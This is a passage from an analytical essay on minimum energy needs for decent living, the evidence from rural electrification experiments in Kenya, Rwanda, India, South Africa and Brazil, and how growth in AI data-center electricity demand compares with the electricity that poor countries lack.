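| Housing | 1.5 GJ | 15 square metres per person, heating, cooling and lighting |
| Health care | 1.5 GJ | Hospitals, medicines and ambulances |
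| Hygiene | 1.5 GJ | Running water, hot water and waste collection |
| Clothing, schools and communication | 2 GJ | 4 kg of new clothes, classrooms, phones and a laptop per household |
| Shared systems | 3 GJ | Power-supply equipment, shops and freight |

The average minimum energy budget is 15.3 GJ of final energy, and national figures range from 13 to 18.4 GJ. Rwanda needs 13.5 GJ, while Kyrgyzstan needs 18.4 GJ because of its climate and the distances people travel. The budget includes 0.4 GJ for communication networks and data centers, equal to about 110 kWh of electricity.

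These totals assume that the world replaces its buildings with very efficient new ones, that households average four people, and that everyone uses the best technology available. With smaller households, more meat and more flying, the average rises to about 24 GJ. With less advanced technology, it rises to 26 GJ. With both changes, it rises to about 40 GJ. The 15.3 GJ figure is therefore best read as what is technically possible, rather than what a poor country could manage today with the equipment it can afford.

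### The Modern Energy Minimum

Decent living energy is calculated from a list of needs, but Moss and colleagues based their minimum on the correlation between electricity use and income. The United Nations has a goal of "modern energy for all", but the usual standard for electricity access is only 50 kWh per person a year in rural areas and 100 kWh in cities, enough for a few lights, a phone charger and an occasional fan. Moss and colleagues proposed adding a target of 1,000 kWh, called the Modern Energy Minimum. To set it, they decided that everyone should have an income of about $2,500 a year and read the matching level of electricity use off their trend line.

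The target includes electricity used outside the home. The 2020 proposal divided it into 300 kWh at home and 700 kWh in the wider economy, while the project page that Moss and colleagues maintain gives 250 and 750. A person meets the minimum only if both amounts are reached, and the amount for the wider economy is a national average. A wealthy Nigerian with a generator doesn't meet it, because Nigeria's factories, offices and farms use too little electricity.

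A single data center serving foreign customers could therefore change the number of people counted as energy poor. In a country of 10 million people that uses 650 kWh per person outside the home each year, a data center drawing 114 MW around the clock would raise that average to 750 kWh. Everyone who already used at least 250 kWh a year at home would then count as having escaped energy poverty.

*Estimating the Modern Energy Minimum Gap* (Attia, 2025) calculates how much more electricity the target would require. It multiplies each country's shortfall below 1,000 kWh generated per person by its population, then adds up the results. The total for 2022 was 1,228 billion kWh, or 4.3% of world generation, which is close to the growth in global electricity demand forecast for 2025 alone. Sub-Saharan Africa, where people use 180 kWh on average, accounts for nearly 75% of the gap. Attia projects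 that the gap could grow by 45% by 2030, mainly because populations are growing quickly in countries with little electricity.

He calls this back-of-the-envelope math, and it probably underestimates what it would take for everyone to reach the minimum, because a country that averages at least 1,000 kWh is counted as having no gap even if half its people have no connection. The calculation also covers only the quantity of electricity generated, not the cost of building power lines or helping people pay their bills. It does show that the missing electricity is small by world standards, but that electricity has to be generated in, or sent to, the countries that lack it.

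### Where consumption has grown

*Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?* (2025) compares actual consumption trends with the energy needed for a decent living standard. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimate that this takes an average of 22 GJ per person with present-day technology. They then allow for unequal energy use within countries, which means the national average must be well above the minimum if the poorest tenth of the population is to have enough.

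How far above depends on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone uses the same amount and 1 when one person uses everything. The multiples in the paper match the formula

required average = minimum × (1 + Gini) / (1 − Gini)

India's minimum energy need is 20.5 GJ per person and its Gini coefficient for energy is 0.3, so it needs an average of 20.5 × 1.3 / 0.7 = 38 GJ per person, but it uses only 17. Across all 119 countries, inequality raises the required average from 22 to 43 GJ. The world uses about 55 GJ of final energy per person, which is enough in total, but half the countries use less than their required average.

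Energy use per person had been growing since 1990 in 39 of the 59 countries with a shortfall and falling in the other 20. Among countries with a surplus, it had been growing in 38 and falling in 22. The main difference was speed, as energy use grew four times as fast on average in the countries with a surplus. That comparison is in GJ per person, which makes growth in poor countries look slower than it would in percentages. A rise from 10 to 10.1 GJ is 1%, while a rise from 100 to 100.4 GJ is four times as large but only 0.4%.

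At the observed rates, India would not have enough energy until after 2050 and Bangladesh until after 2080, and 18% of countries would still fall short in 2100. Fourteen of the 59 countries, including Brazil and South Africa, already use enough energy to end their shortfall if distribution were as equal as in Norway or Slovenia.

The energy data end in 2015, before the boom in AI data centers, and the researchers estimated most years by rescaling figures for 2011. The trends are a useful check on Andreessen's expectation that the gap between rich and poor countries will close if energy production expands massively. Production expanded over those 25 years, but at that pace poorer countries as a group would need more than a century to catch up.

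*New demand goals for energy and climate resilience* (Bento, Grubler and Nakicenovic, *Science*, 2026) ranks people instead of countries by energy use. Its data cover 6.1 billion people and about three-quarters of the world's final energy use. Almost 3 billion of these people each use less than 18 GJ a year, and together they use 9% of the total. The top 1.7%, about 100 million people, each use more than 300 GJ a year and together use 33%. Bringing everyone up to a decent living standard would take about 68 billion GJ a year, close to the 70 billion GJ that the top group uses beyond 300 GJ per person.

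The figures for the rich are much less certain than those for the poor. According to the supplement by Bento and colleagues, the original survey data left out the United States, Japan and the Gulf states, and largely missed the very rich everywhere. They filled part of this gap by estimating energy use from income, assuming that 10% more income goes with about 8.6% more energy, or 11% more for the highest slice of top earners' income. Under this preferred assumption, the top 1% use 80 billion GJ. Without the steeper rate at the top, they use 45 billion. Energy use is extremely unequal in both versions, but the size of the top share depends heavily on the assumption.

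Bento and colleagues want governments to tax consumption above 300 GJ and spend some of the revenue on ending energy poverty. The similarity between the 68 and 70 billion GJ shows that the shortage is modest compared with use at the top, but it doesn't show that cutting that use would end the shortage. Even if billionaires burned less jet fuel, someone would still have to pay for power plants and lines in Chad before people there had more electricity.

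### Whether minimums are too low

Few people with a choice would live on a decent-living energy budget, with 15 square metres each and one laptop among four. Households keep buying more energy as their incomes rise, which suggests they value it. Even the promoters of the Modern Energy Minimum regard it as a milestone. Energy for Growth Hub notes that an average American uses 1,000 kWh in a month and says consumption in poor countries must keep growing past the target, perhaps to 5,000 or 10,000 kWh.

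Shastry and Elkind argue that low targets are also below what an economy needs to grow. A country could meet the 50 to 100 kWh access standard while its hospitals ran on diesel generators and its farmers irrigated by hand. They think the Modern Energy Minimum is also too narrow, because electricity is only about a fifth of final energy use, and steel, cement, shipping and farming still depend heavily on fuels. They associate early industrialization with about 40 GJ of primary energy per person and modern, highly developed economies with 100 GJ or more. South Korea went from 10 to 100 GJ in 26 years, and China did so in 51.

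Researchers who estimate minimum energy needs can reply that they are answering a different question. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues asked how little energy could provide everyone with a decent life. They acknowledge that such estimates tend to be too low, because it is easier to omit something than to count it twice. But even their higher estimate of 40 GJ per person a year is below the 55 GJ the world already uses. Construction needn't add much. Vogel and colleagues cite modelling for Brazil, India and South Africa in which building the missing homes, roads and other infrastructure takes less than 5 GJ per person a year.

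This reply leaves out how a poor country would earn the money for those homes and hospitals. It would probably need factories, which need reliable power, so Shastry and Elkind are right that poor countries should aim well above the minimum. This strengthens the case for building power supply in Ethiopia or Bangladesh, but not in Virginia.

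## Experiments and natural experiments in supplying electricity

Households with electricity usually differ from those without it in other ways. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019), in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, found that connected households in western Kenya owned more land and livestock, and more often had walls of brick or cement instead of mud. Simply comparing the two groups would therefore confuse the effects of electricity with the effects of whatever had made the connected households richer. Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Randomized experiments avoid it by selecting at random who is offered electricity.

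### Connections at random prices in Kenya

Lee and colleagues persuaded Kenya's Rural Electrification Authority to offer connections at prices set by lottery. They chose 150 communities, each comprising the homes within 600 metres of a transformer, and interviewed 2,289 households that had no connection. Households in 75 communities faced the usual price of $398, while those in the other 75 had eight weeks to accept a discount. Connection was free in a third of the discounted communities, $171 in another third and $284 in the rest.

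Nearly every household accepted a free connection, but only 24% bought one at $171, 7% at $284 and about 1% at the full price. The government was planning a national program around a price of $171 and had expected many more people to pay it.

The new customers used very little electricity, averaging 10.8 kWh a month in the second follow-up survey, about 32 months after connection. The average household in the study had 5.3 people, so this is 24 kWh per person a year, half the UN's rural access standard and a tenth of the household part of the Modern Energy Minimum. Some households bought a television or an iron, and they spent about a dollar a month less on kerosene.

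Lee and colleagues found no detectable effect on assets, consumption, health or children's test scores after 16 or 32 months. On an index combining the economic outcomes, connected households scored 0.02 standard deviations higher, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.14. This rules out a large gain but not a small one. Life satisfaction did rise. That may be a real benefit that the other measures missed, or people may have told the surveyors what they thought the surveyors wanted to hear.

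### What a connection was worth

Connecting every home in an average community of about 85 households would cost $62,618, or $739 each. Lee and colleagues estimated the benefit by adding up the most that each household would pay, which they inferred from the take-up at each price. The total was $12,421, or $147 each, about a fifth of the cost.

They checked this against the value of the electricity itself. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the yearly benefit to a household beyond what it pays for power is

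surplus = price × quantity / (2 × elasticity)

where the elasticity is the percentage by which a household cuts its use when the price rises by 1%. At $0.12 per kWh, 120 kWh a year and an elasticity of 0.3, chosen here for illustration, the surplus is $24 a year. Discounted at 15% a year indefinitely, that is worth $160 today. Lee and colleagues got $98 to $293 for different elasticities. For a household using 190 kWh a month, the average in Nairobi, they got $1,857 to $5,572, well above the cost of a connection. The connections had little value mainly because people used them so little.

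Some households wanted a connection but couldn't raise the money in eight weeks. In a survey before the offers, 58% said they would pay $171 with no deadline, but only 27% said they would pay it within six weeks, close to the 24% who actually paid. Credit would clearly have helped, but even going by the no-deadline answers, the benefits would match the costs only if the keenest sixth of households valued a connection at $2,920 on average, in a region where most people live on less than $1,000 a year. Lee and colleagues also mention blackouts and red tape, which may have lowered demand. The average household waited seven months for its connection.

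A more basic objection is that poor people can't pay much for anything, however much it would improve their lives. If a government valued a dollar of benefit to these households five times as much as a dollar to taxpayers, a connection would roughly break even. But this is a weak argument for connections, because the same weighting applies to cash. A household that valued a connection at $147 would gain about five times as much from receiving the $739 in cash.

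### Up to ten years on the grid in Rwanda

Thirty-two months may be too short for people to save for appliances or start businesses. Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years After*, returned to 41 rural communities in Rwanda that had joined the grid up to ten years earlier, eight or nine on average. Connected households averaged 8.1 kWh a month, and half used 4 kWh or less. Use had not grown since 2013. Only 23% owned any appliance besides lamps, phones and radios, and 4.5% used an appliance to earn money. About half the households in these communities still had no connection.

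Prepaid-meter records for 147,074 rural households elsewhere in Rwanda show the same low, flat consumption. Supply was fairly reliable, so blackouts don't explain it. A few businesses that depend on electricity did appear, including welders in 29% of the communities.

Masselus and colleagues had no comparison group without the grid, so they can't say how much electricity changed incomes, though 8 kWh a month seems unlikely to have changed them much. They conclude that economic development can't easily justify the cost of the lines, though fairness might, and that small solar systems could more cheaply supply most of the electricity these households use.

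### Small and large villages in India

From 2005, India's national electrification program, Rajiv Gandhi Grameen Vidyutikaran Yojana (RGGVY), extended or strengthened supply in over 400,000 villages. It provided lines and transformers for irrigation pumps, shops and small industry, as well as free connections for poor households.

In the program's first wave, a village qualified only if it had a neighborhood of at least 300 people. In *Out of the Darkness and into the Light?*, Burlig and Preonas (2024) compared villages just above and just below this cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. A village whose largest neighborhood had 310 people should be much like one whose largest had 290, except that it qualified. Villages couldn't inflate their numbers to qualify, because the government used a census from four years before it announced the program. The main comparisons include over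 10,000 villages.

Qualifying raised the share of villages with commercial power by 4.3 percentage points and added about half an hour of commercial supply a day. Burlig and Preonas found no detectable effect on spending, jobs, the number of firms or school enrolment after three to five years. They ruled out an increase of more than 2% in spending per person.

That 2% limit is for only half an hour of electricity a day, so it doesn't rule out larger gains from longer supply. To estimate the effect of ten hours a day, the typical supply in a village with commercial power, Burlig and Preonas had to scale up the result, which also increased the uncertainty. They could then rule out only gains above about 25%. The data can't exclude a 10% rise in spending, which would matter a great deal to a poor village.

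Comparing villages near the cutoff doesn't measure the effect on larger villages, so Burlig and Preonas also compared districts that got funds early with districts that got them later or not at all, before and after the program began. This requires the stronger assumption that the districts would otherwise have followed similar trends. In a group of smaller villages, with a median population of 1,043, they could rule out spending gains above 30% from connecting every household. In a group with a median population of 2,076, their best estimate was that spending would nearly double, but the confidence interval ran from a 40% fall to more than a tripling. Other data make a real gain in larger villages more believable. In villages of over 3,000 people, the number of firms rose by about 10% and their employment by 9%, while smaller villages showed no such growth.

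Burlig and Preonas then calculated the 20-year internal rate of return, the annual return a project earns on its cost. Development agencies often look for at least 10% to 12%.

| Village population | Return, all districts | Return, districts with at least 10 hours of power a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0% | Below 0% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 33% | 75% |

These returns include only the value of households' own electricity use, calculated with the same kind of formula as in Kenya, so they don't depend on the very uncertain estimates of spending. Much of the difference comes from the cost of reaching each home. Burlig and Preonas assume 1.8 million rupees per village plus 2,200 per household. With five people to a household, that is 32,200 rupees per home in a village of 300 people and 6,700 in a village of 2,000.

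The estimated use per new connection was 54 kWh a month in the smaller villages and 73 in the larger ones, five to seven times as much as in Kenya. These figures are probably too high, because some of the extra consumption attributed to newly connected homes may have come from existing customers. The 75% return also comes from districts that already had good supply and may have had other advantages. But it is consistent with the plausible idea that reliable power is worth most in places with enough customers to support a business.

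### The large gains reported in South Africa and Brazil

Earlier researchers found much bigger effects. In *The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment*, Dinkelman (2010) studied what happened when rural homes in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, were connected to electricity after apartheid. Within five years, electrification raised women's employment by 9 to 9.5 percentage points, from a base of 7%. She argues that electricity freed women from housework and made small home businesses possible.

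The government chose where to build, so she needed something that affected a community's chance of getting power without otherwise affecting jobs. Economists call this an instrument. She used the slope of the land, because power lines cost more to build on steep ground. In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect of electricity = (extra job growth in flat areas) / (extra electrification in flat areas)

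Suppose the share of homes with electricity rose by 20 percentage points more in flat areas than in steep ones, and women's employment rose by 2 points more. The estimated effect of connecting all homes, starting from none, is then 2 / 0.20 = 10 points. But roads are also cheaper to build on flat land, and roads help people get to work. If roads account for 1 of the 2 points, the true effect of electricity is 1 / 0.20 = 5 points, half the estimate.

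Dinkelman ran several checks for this, including a placebo test. But Bensch, Gotz and Peters (2020), in *Effects of rural electrification on employment*, found that slope was related to employment even in areas without electricity, where it can't have worked through power lines, and that it also affected roads. They also found that slope was a weak instrument: it predicted electrification poorly, which makes the estimate unreliable. Women may well have gained jobs from electrification, but the estimate is weak evidence of how many.

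In later joint work, Dinkelman estimated that electrification drew people into newly electrified areas, which crowded the land and cut the local welfare gains by about 40%.

The Brazilian evidence seems closer to the claims about energy and human development, because it measures the HDI directly. In *Development Effects of Electrification*, Lipscomb, Mobarak and Barham (2013) simulated the grid that Brazil would have built between 1960 and 2000 if geography alone had determined its layout. Their program scored about 32,500 points for hydropower, put plants at the best sites first, and searched for the cheapest lines to link them. It counted everywhere within 50 km of a simulated plant or substation as electrified. They used the simulated grid as an instrument for the real one, and reported large gains in counties' HDI and housing values.

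These results have not held up. Ankel-Peters, Bensch and Vance (2023), in *Spotlight on Researcher Decisions*, describe a first error, an inconsistent definition of the Amazon region. Members of the original team published a correction in 2021 with different controls and still reported gains. Ankel-Peters and colleagues then found that the HDI data mixed the index's pre-1990 and post-1990 definitions. The simulation also produced a different "cheapest" grid each time it ran, because it compared only 80,000 of a vast number of possible networks. After corrections, the effect on the HDI was zero, and the effect on housing values was 17% of the average and not statistically significant.

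Their latest critique, *Comment on "Development Effects of Electrification"* (Ankel-Peters, Bensch and Vance, 2026), is forthcoming in the journal that published the original paper. It reports that most runs of the simulation yield a weak instrument, and that the main results usually lose significance once the coding errors are corrected. This shows only that the simulated grid can't measure electricity's effect on Brazil, not that there was none. In a 2025 paper on deforestation, Szerman, Assunção and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, report that crop yields improved in places suited to hydropower. Better harvests could raise incomes, but this is a much narrower finding than a large rise in human development.

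### Why the results differ

In *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development?*, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019) attribute part of the difference between the large and small effects to methods, since instruments based on geography may also pick up the effects of roads and other investments. In *Rural electrification, the credibility revolution, and the limits of evidence-based policy*, Ankel-Peters and Schmidt (2025) add that they know of no electrification study that used an instrument and reported no effect, which suggests that researchers or journals may favor positive results. Ankel-Peters also helped write the Rwandan study and the critiques of the South African and Brazilian papers, so much of the skeptical evidence comes from one group. The Kenyan experiment and the Indian study are independent of that group.

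The programs also differed in scale. Brazil built power plants and expanded its transmission network from 2,359 km of lines in 1950 to 167,443 km in 2000, supplying factories, schools and clinics as well as homes. A county-level study over several decades can include the benefits of jobs at a new factory, even for people whose homes have no power. The Kenyan experiment connected scattered homes near existing transformers. Lee and colleagues looked for effects on neighbors and found none, but their estimates were imprecise.

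Income matters because electricity is of little use to people who can't afford appliances. When the United States began its rural electrification program in 1935, its income per person was about eight times that of Kenya or India when they began theirs. The American program also helped families finance appliances and taught farmers to use electricity for cooling milk and irrigating fields. These advantages may explain much of its success. Lee and colleagues also cite Fetter and Usmani, who found that RGGVY raised non-farm employment more in Indian villages that were benefiting from a boom in the price of guar, a bean crop. But Lee and colleagues note that the benefits of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a huge American power and development program, were about the same in counties with and without manufacturing.

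Large effects may also take time to appear, since the studies that find them often cover decades. But Rwanda's flat electricity consumption suggests that time isn't enough if people stay too poor to buy appliances.

The random prices in Kenya allowed Lee and colleagues to look for differences among neighbors. They estimated that 22% of households would connect at $171 or more but not at the highest prices, while 67% would connect only at a lower price or for free. The effect of a free connection is an average over both groups:

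average effect = (22 × effect on keener group + 67 × effect on the rest) / 89

They estimated the effect on the keener group from the communities offered the $171 price, then used that to calculate the effect on the rest. The keener households increased the number of types of appliance they owned by 83%, while the others showed no significant change. The keener group also seemed more likely to find work or run a business, though most of these differences could be due to chance. These households had already been earning about $24 a month, compared with $12 for the others, and were twice as likely to have a bank account. If the pattern is real, extending the grid could widen inequality within a poor village even as it raises average income.

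### What carries over to power for AI

All these programs brought electricity to people or places that lacked it, so none of them measures the effect of supplying power to a data center or of supplying more to an American household that already has plenty.

These studies weaken the idea that poor people automatically move up the cross-country curve once they get power. Countries on the steep part of that curve were also building factories, roads and clinics as their electricity use grew. An electricity connection without those things seems to help much less.

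The studies also suggest that a shortage of power plants was not the main obstacle in these villages. A data center campus drawing 1 GW all year uses as much electricity as 67 million newly connected Kenyan households using 10.8 kWh a month each. The main expenses were the poles and wires, and then the appliances. A new gas plant in Virginia would not make either cheaper in Kenya. A data center in a poor country could do more good if it paid for local lines or made supply steadier for nearby towns and businesses, since the Indian results suggest that larger places gain most from reliable power. Case histories of industrial projects are a better test of whether that happens.

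Some of these households might still gain from AI services. In the Kenyan comparison group, only 12% had a grid connection by the follow-up surveys, but 85% owned a mobile phone. Many of those phones may have been too basic to run a chatbot.

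## Statistics on who receives the new electricity

Data centers worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). One TWh is a billion kWh. The agency expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand, and expects consumption at AI-focused sites to triple over the same period. The totals include data centers that stream films and store company records, so they overstate AI's use.

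The agency published the newest edition of its main annual report, the *World Energy Outlook*, in November 2026. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, reports that its main scenarios are close to the previous year's, despite the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gives data centre demand of roughly 1,000 TWh for 2030 in the scenario based on governments' firmly developed policies. The calculations below use the earlier projection of 950 TWh, which is about 5% lower, though some of the difference may be rounding.

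Announced projects would use much more. 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the *Outlook*, says that fewer than 100 AI projects would together need 50 GW, roughly the United Kingdom's peak demand. At full power all year, they would use 438 TWh, almost the entire increase that the IEA expects from all data centers by 2030. But announced capacity is a poor guide to how much electricity data centers will use. The IEA doesn't expect every project to go ahead, and it notes that operators fill their buildings with servers gradually and often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first.

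### Where demand is growing

World electricity demand should rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*. Data centers would account for 465 TWh of that growth, or about 9%. In the United States, they would account for about half of the growth, or some 210 TWh. It is therefore largely true that the United States needs new power plants because of AI, but this isn't true of the world as a whole.

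| Region | Expected growth in demand, 2025 to 2030 (TWh) | Share of world growth |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2,600 | 48% |
| India | 570 | 11% |
| United States | 420 | 8% |
| European Union | 300 | 6% |
| Everywhere else | 1,510 | 28% |

The last row is the world total minus the other rows. All these figures are approximate. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts world demand in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, a revision of 400 TWh, which is nearly as large as the whole expected increase from data centers.

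Much of the growth in electricity use in poorer countries should improve people's lives. Industry accounts for a third of India's expected increase, air conditioning for more than a fifth, and farming and transport together for about a fifth. In emerging economies outside China, about 85% of households experience dangerous or uncomfortable heat but fewer than 20% have air conditioning, according to 金融界. Hardly any of this growth depends on AI companies paying for power plants.

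The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that the United States accounted for 45% of data centers' electricity use, China for 25% and Europe for 15%. It expected the United States and China to provide nearly 80% of the growth to 2030. The International Institute of Refrigeration's summary of the *World Energy Outlook 2025* says that data centers' demand will double only in the United States, China and the EU. "Only" is too strong, since India and Malaysia are also building data centers, but the three do dominate.

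About 85% of the 666 million people without electricity in 2023 lived in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the World Bank, the IEA and their partner agencies. *Energy and AI* estimates that data centers in Africa consumed less than 1 kWh per person in 2024 and projects just under 2 kWh by 2030. For the United States, it projects a rise from about 540 kWh per person to over 1,200 in the same period. That increase is more than three times the average person's total electricity use in sub-Saharan Africa.

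A data center can benefit people far away, since someone in Lagos can use a chatbot that runs in Virginia. IEA (2025) slides show that emerging economies other than China have half of the world's internet users but less than a tenth of data center capacity. Their residents already rely on servers abroad, but the electricity, construction work and property taxes stay where the servers are.

AI might also raise electricity use by making economies grow faster. The IEA's modelling suggests this could add 1 to 4% to world energy demand in 2035. Most of the effect would be in rich countries, particularly the United States, because they have more of the office work that AI can speed up.

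### Whether a contract adds a power plant

Companies can gain more than electricity from this expansion. They can also sign contracts for a plant's future output, or take equipment and grid connections that other projects need, and their suppliers earn profits. A company can gain one of these without the others. For example, a technology company may own the rights to a nuclear plant's output years before its data center uses any power, and a turbine manufacturer may profit from a plant that never runs.

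The usual contract is a power purchase agreement, in which a customer promises to buy a plant's output for many years at an agreed price. The developer of a new plant can show the agreement to a bank as evidence that the plant will earn enough to repay a loan. If no other buyer would have made the promise, the data center is an anchor customer and its contract results in an additional plant.

A contract to buy power from a plant that would have kept running anyway does not by itself add any generation. If a nuclear plant produces 8 TWh a year for a region's homes and businesses, and a new data center buys and uses all of it, the other customers still need 8 TWh. That power may come from running existing gas plants longer, building new plants, or importing electricity. Total generation can therefore rise, but the increase comes from the data center's added demand and would be the same whoever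 held the nuclear contract.

Two American nuclear deals differ in how much they add to the electricity supply. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island that had closed in 2019. Its owner, Constellation, plans to restart the reactor, which will add 835 MW to the grid's current supply. In 2025, Amazon contracted for up to 1,920 MW from Talen's Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, which has run since the 1980s. At 90% of full output, this is about 15 TWh a year, nearly all of which other customers could otherwise have bought.

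Meta's 2025 agreement with the Clinton plant in Illinois is harder to classify. It covers 1,121 MW for 20 years from 2027, when a state subsidy for the plant ends. Only 30 MW of that is new, from improvements to the reactor. But Constellation had planned to close Clinton until Illinois introduced the subsidy, so Meta's money may keep the plant open. If the plant would otherwise have closed, the contract preserves about 9 TWh a year. If Illinois would have renewed the subsidy, or rising power prices would have kept the plant profitable, the contract preserves no generation, though it might save taxpayers or ratepayers the cost of the subsidy.

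Buying power from a new plant doesn't necessarily add supply. A developer with a good site and several interested buyers would probably have built its solar farm without the data center. A new plant can also delay another by taking a turbine or a place in the connection queue that the other plant needed. Conversely, buying from an old plant can lead to new ones later if it raises the price that generators expect to earn. So the gigawatts a company has under contract, the figure companies tend to publish, don't show how much supply it has added.

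### Gas plants at data centers

On-site plants more clearly add to the electricity supply, because companies usually build them for a particular data center. Slow grid connections have pushed American developers toward on-site gas. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas may power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, but calls the estimate highly uncertain. When the agency checked the American projects by satellite, only about a fifth had started clearing land or building.

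A data center that relies on its own power plants needs spare ones to cover breakdowns and the sudden swings in power use that AI causes. The IEA calculates that developers have to build 30 to 70% more capacity than the data center's demand. If 15 to 27 GW is the capacity of the plants, they could serve 9 GW (15 / 1.7) to 21 GW (27 / 1.3) of demand. If the data centers ran constantly, they would use 77 to 182 TWh a year, or 17 to 39% of the expected worldwide growth in data centers' electricity consumption.

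Neighbors get no electricity from a data center's on-site plant unless the plant connects to the grid, as OpenAI hopes its plants will. They also don't have to compete with the data center for grid power. But on-site plants waste scarce equipment. On a large grid, many customers can share the same spare plants, because their demand doesn't all peak at the same moment and the plants don't all break down together. A data center off the grid needs its own spare plants, which sit idle most of the time.

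Off-grid data centers could help a grid if they connected to one. The IEA expects data centers to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, which could cut their demand from the grid during shortages. Most developers still prefer a grid connection, and it isn't clear that on-site gas is faster at scale, given how long they now wait for turbines.

### Turbines, transformers and grid connections

Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. Factories can't expand output that fast, so new customers wait longer or pay more. Data centers account for an unknown share of the increase in orders. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* attributes the expected growth in gas power mainly to rising American demand, about half of which comes from data centers, and to Middle Eastern countries replacing oil plants with gas ones.

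Transformers, which change voltage so that electricity can travel long distances and enter buildings safely, were scarce before most of the current AI projects began. In early 2025, the IEA reported waits of up to four years for large ones and prices about 75% higher than in 2019. Every kind of power project needs transformers, including solar farms and village electrification, so the shortage could in principle affect even poor countries that never buy a gas turbine.

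Grid connections are scarce too. Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting in connection queues. That figure includes wind and solar farms and batteries as well as data centers and other large loads, so it doesn't measure demand alone. Not all of these projects will be built, since developers often apply in several places and proceed in one.

A data center can reserve more grid capacity than it uses. If it reserves 500 MW and uses 200 MW for its first three years, the grid operator may have to keep the other 300 MW free while a factory or a housing estate waits for a connection. Flexible connection agreements can reduce this problem by letting customers connect sooner if they agree to use less when the lines are full. The IEA estimates that such agreements could make room for 750 to 900 GW of the projects in the queues, and that better equipment on existing lines could make room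 for another 450 to 700 GW.

Power lines are expensive as well as slow to build. The world spends about $400 billion a year on grids, and the IEA says this must rise by roughly half by 2030 to meet expected demand. Unlike a turbine, a grid connection can't be moved between countries. A data center that takes the last spare capacity at a substation in Ohio may delay a factory there, but it doesn't affect a clinic waiting for a connection in Malawi.

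### Who earns the money

The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on long-term investments in 2025 and should spend about 75% more in 2026, for a total of at least $700 billion. Kauf (2026) notes in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, that five of these companies now invest more than the whole world does in oil and gas production. 金融界 puts all data center investment at $565 billion in 2025 and about $4 trillion in total by 2030.

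Suppliers pay for materials and wages out of these sums, so their profits are much smaller. Most of the money buys chips, servers and buildings rather than power equipment. To find out which energy companies investors expect to gain, the IEA examined share prices since the launch of ChatGPT. It found no general rise across the energy sector, because AI's demand is too small relative to the whole sector. But the share prices of gas turbine makers, electrical equipment manufacturers, some nuclear companies and some energy startups had become more closely tied to AI.

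Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong, but the pattern is consistent with demand rising faster than factories can expand. Three companies, GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan, make most of the world's large gas turbines. While their order books are full, they can raise prices on every turbine they sell, including those for customers unconnected to AI. Their shareholders gain, and so do some of their workers, most of whom live in rich countries. If gains to poor people are given more weight, a dollar of this profit counts for much less than a dollar off an electricity bill in Dhaka.

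High profits could eventually help other buyers if they lead manufacturers to expand their factories. Turbines and transformers may then be cheaper and easier to get in the 2030s, especially if demand from AI slows. Technology companies may also pay for early versions of equipment that later becomes cheap. The IEA mentions a data center operator's agreement to buy the largest battery ever by energy stored, four times the size of the previous largest. Cheap long-lasting batteries would be useful in African countries with plenty of sun and weak grids. This may be the best argument that spending on power for AI will help people far from any data center, but the gains are in the future and nobody has measured them.

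### Ireland's average and its households

Ireland's Central Statistics Office publishes data centers' metered electricity consumption separately, which few countries do. Data centers' share of metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 14% in 2021 and 22% in 2024. Households' share fell from 33% in 2021 to 28% in 2024. Data centers used more that year than urban homes, which used 18%.

Data centers used about 4.0 TWh in 2021 and 7.0 TWh in 2024, while the population grew from about 5.1 million to 5.4 million. The per-person figures below are calculated from these numbers and the percentages, and rounded to the nearest 50 kWh.

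| Use per person (kWh a year) | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 800 | 1,300 | +500 |
| Households | 1,850 | 1,650 | −200 |
| All other users | 2,950 | 2,950 | 0 |
| National total | 5,600 | 5,900 | +300 |

Ireland's electricity consumption per person rose by about 5%, and data centers account for the whole increase. The amount people used at home fell by about 11%. Based on the rise in consumption per person, Pasternak's curve would predict a gain of about 0.005 in Ireland's HDI.

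Data centers didn't necessarily cause the fall in household use. Many people worked from home in 2021 because of the pandemic, and electricity prices rose sharply in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. More efficient appliances probably reduced use too, and a household that buys less electricity for the same light and heat is better off. Irish people may also have gained from data centers through tax revenue or jobs. But a claim that the extra 300 kWh raised welfare needs direct evidence of those gains, because the electricity itself went into servers, many of which serve customers in other countries.

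### How the increase compares with the electricity that poor countries lack

The Modern Energy Minimum is a proposed floor of 1,000 kWh of electricity per person a year. Attia put the worldwide shortfall from this floor at 1,228 TWh in 2022. Data centers' consumption is expected to increase by 465 TWh between 2025 and 2030, which is 38% of the 2022 shortfall and about half of sub-Saharan Africa's part of it. If the shortfall grows by 45% by 2030, as Attia projects, the increase would equal 26% of the 2030 shortfall. 465 TWh would raise 567 million people from 180 kWh a year, the average in sub-Saharan Africa, to 1,000 kWh.

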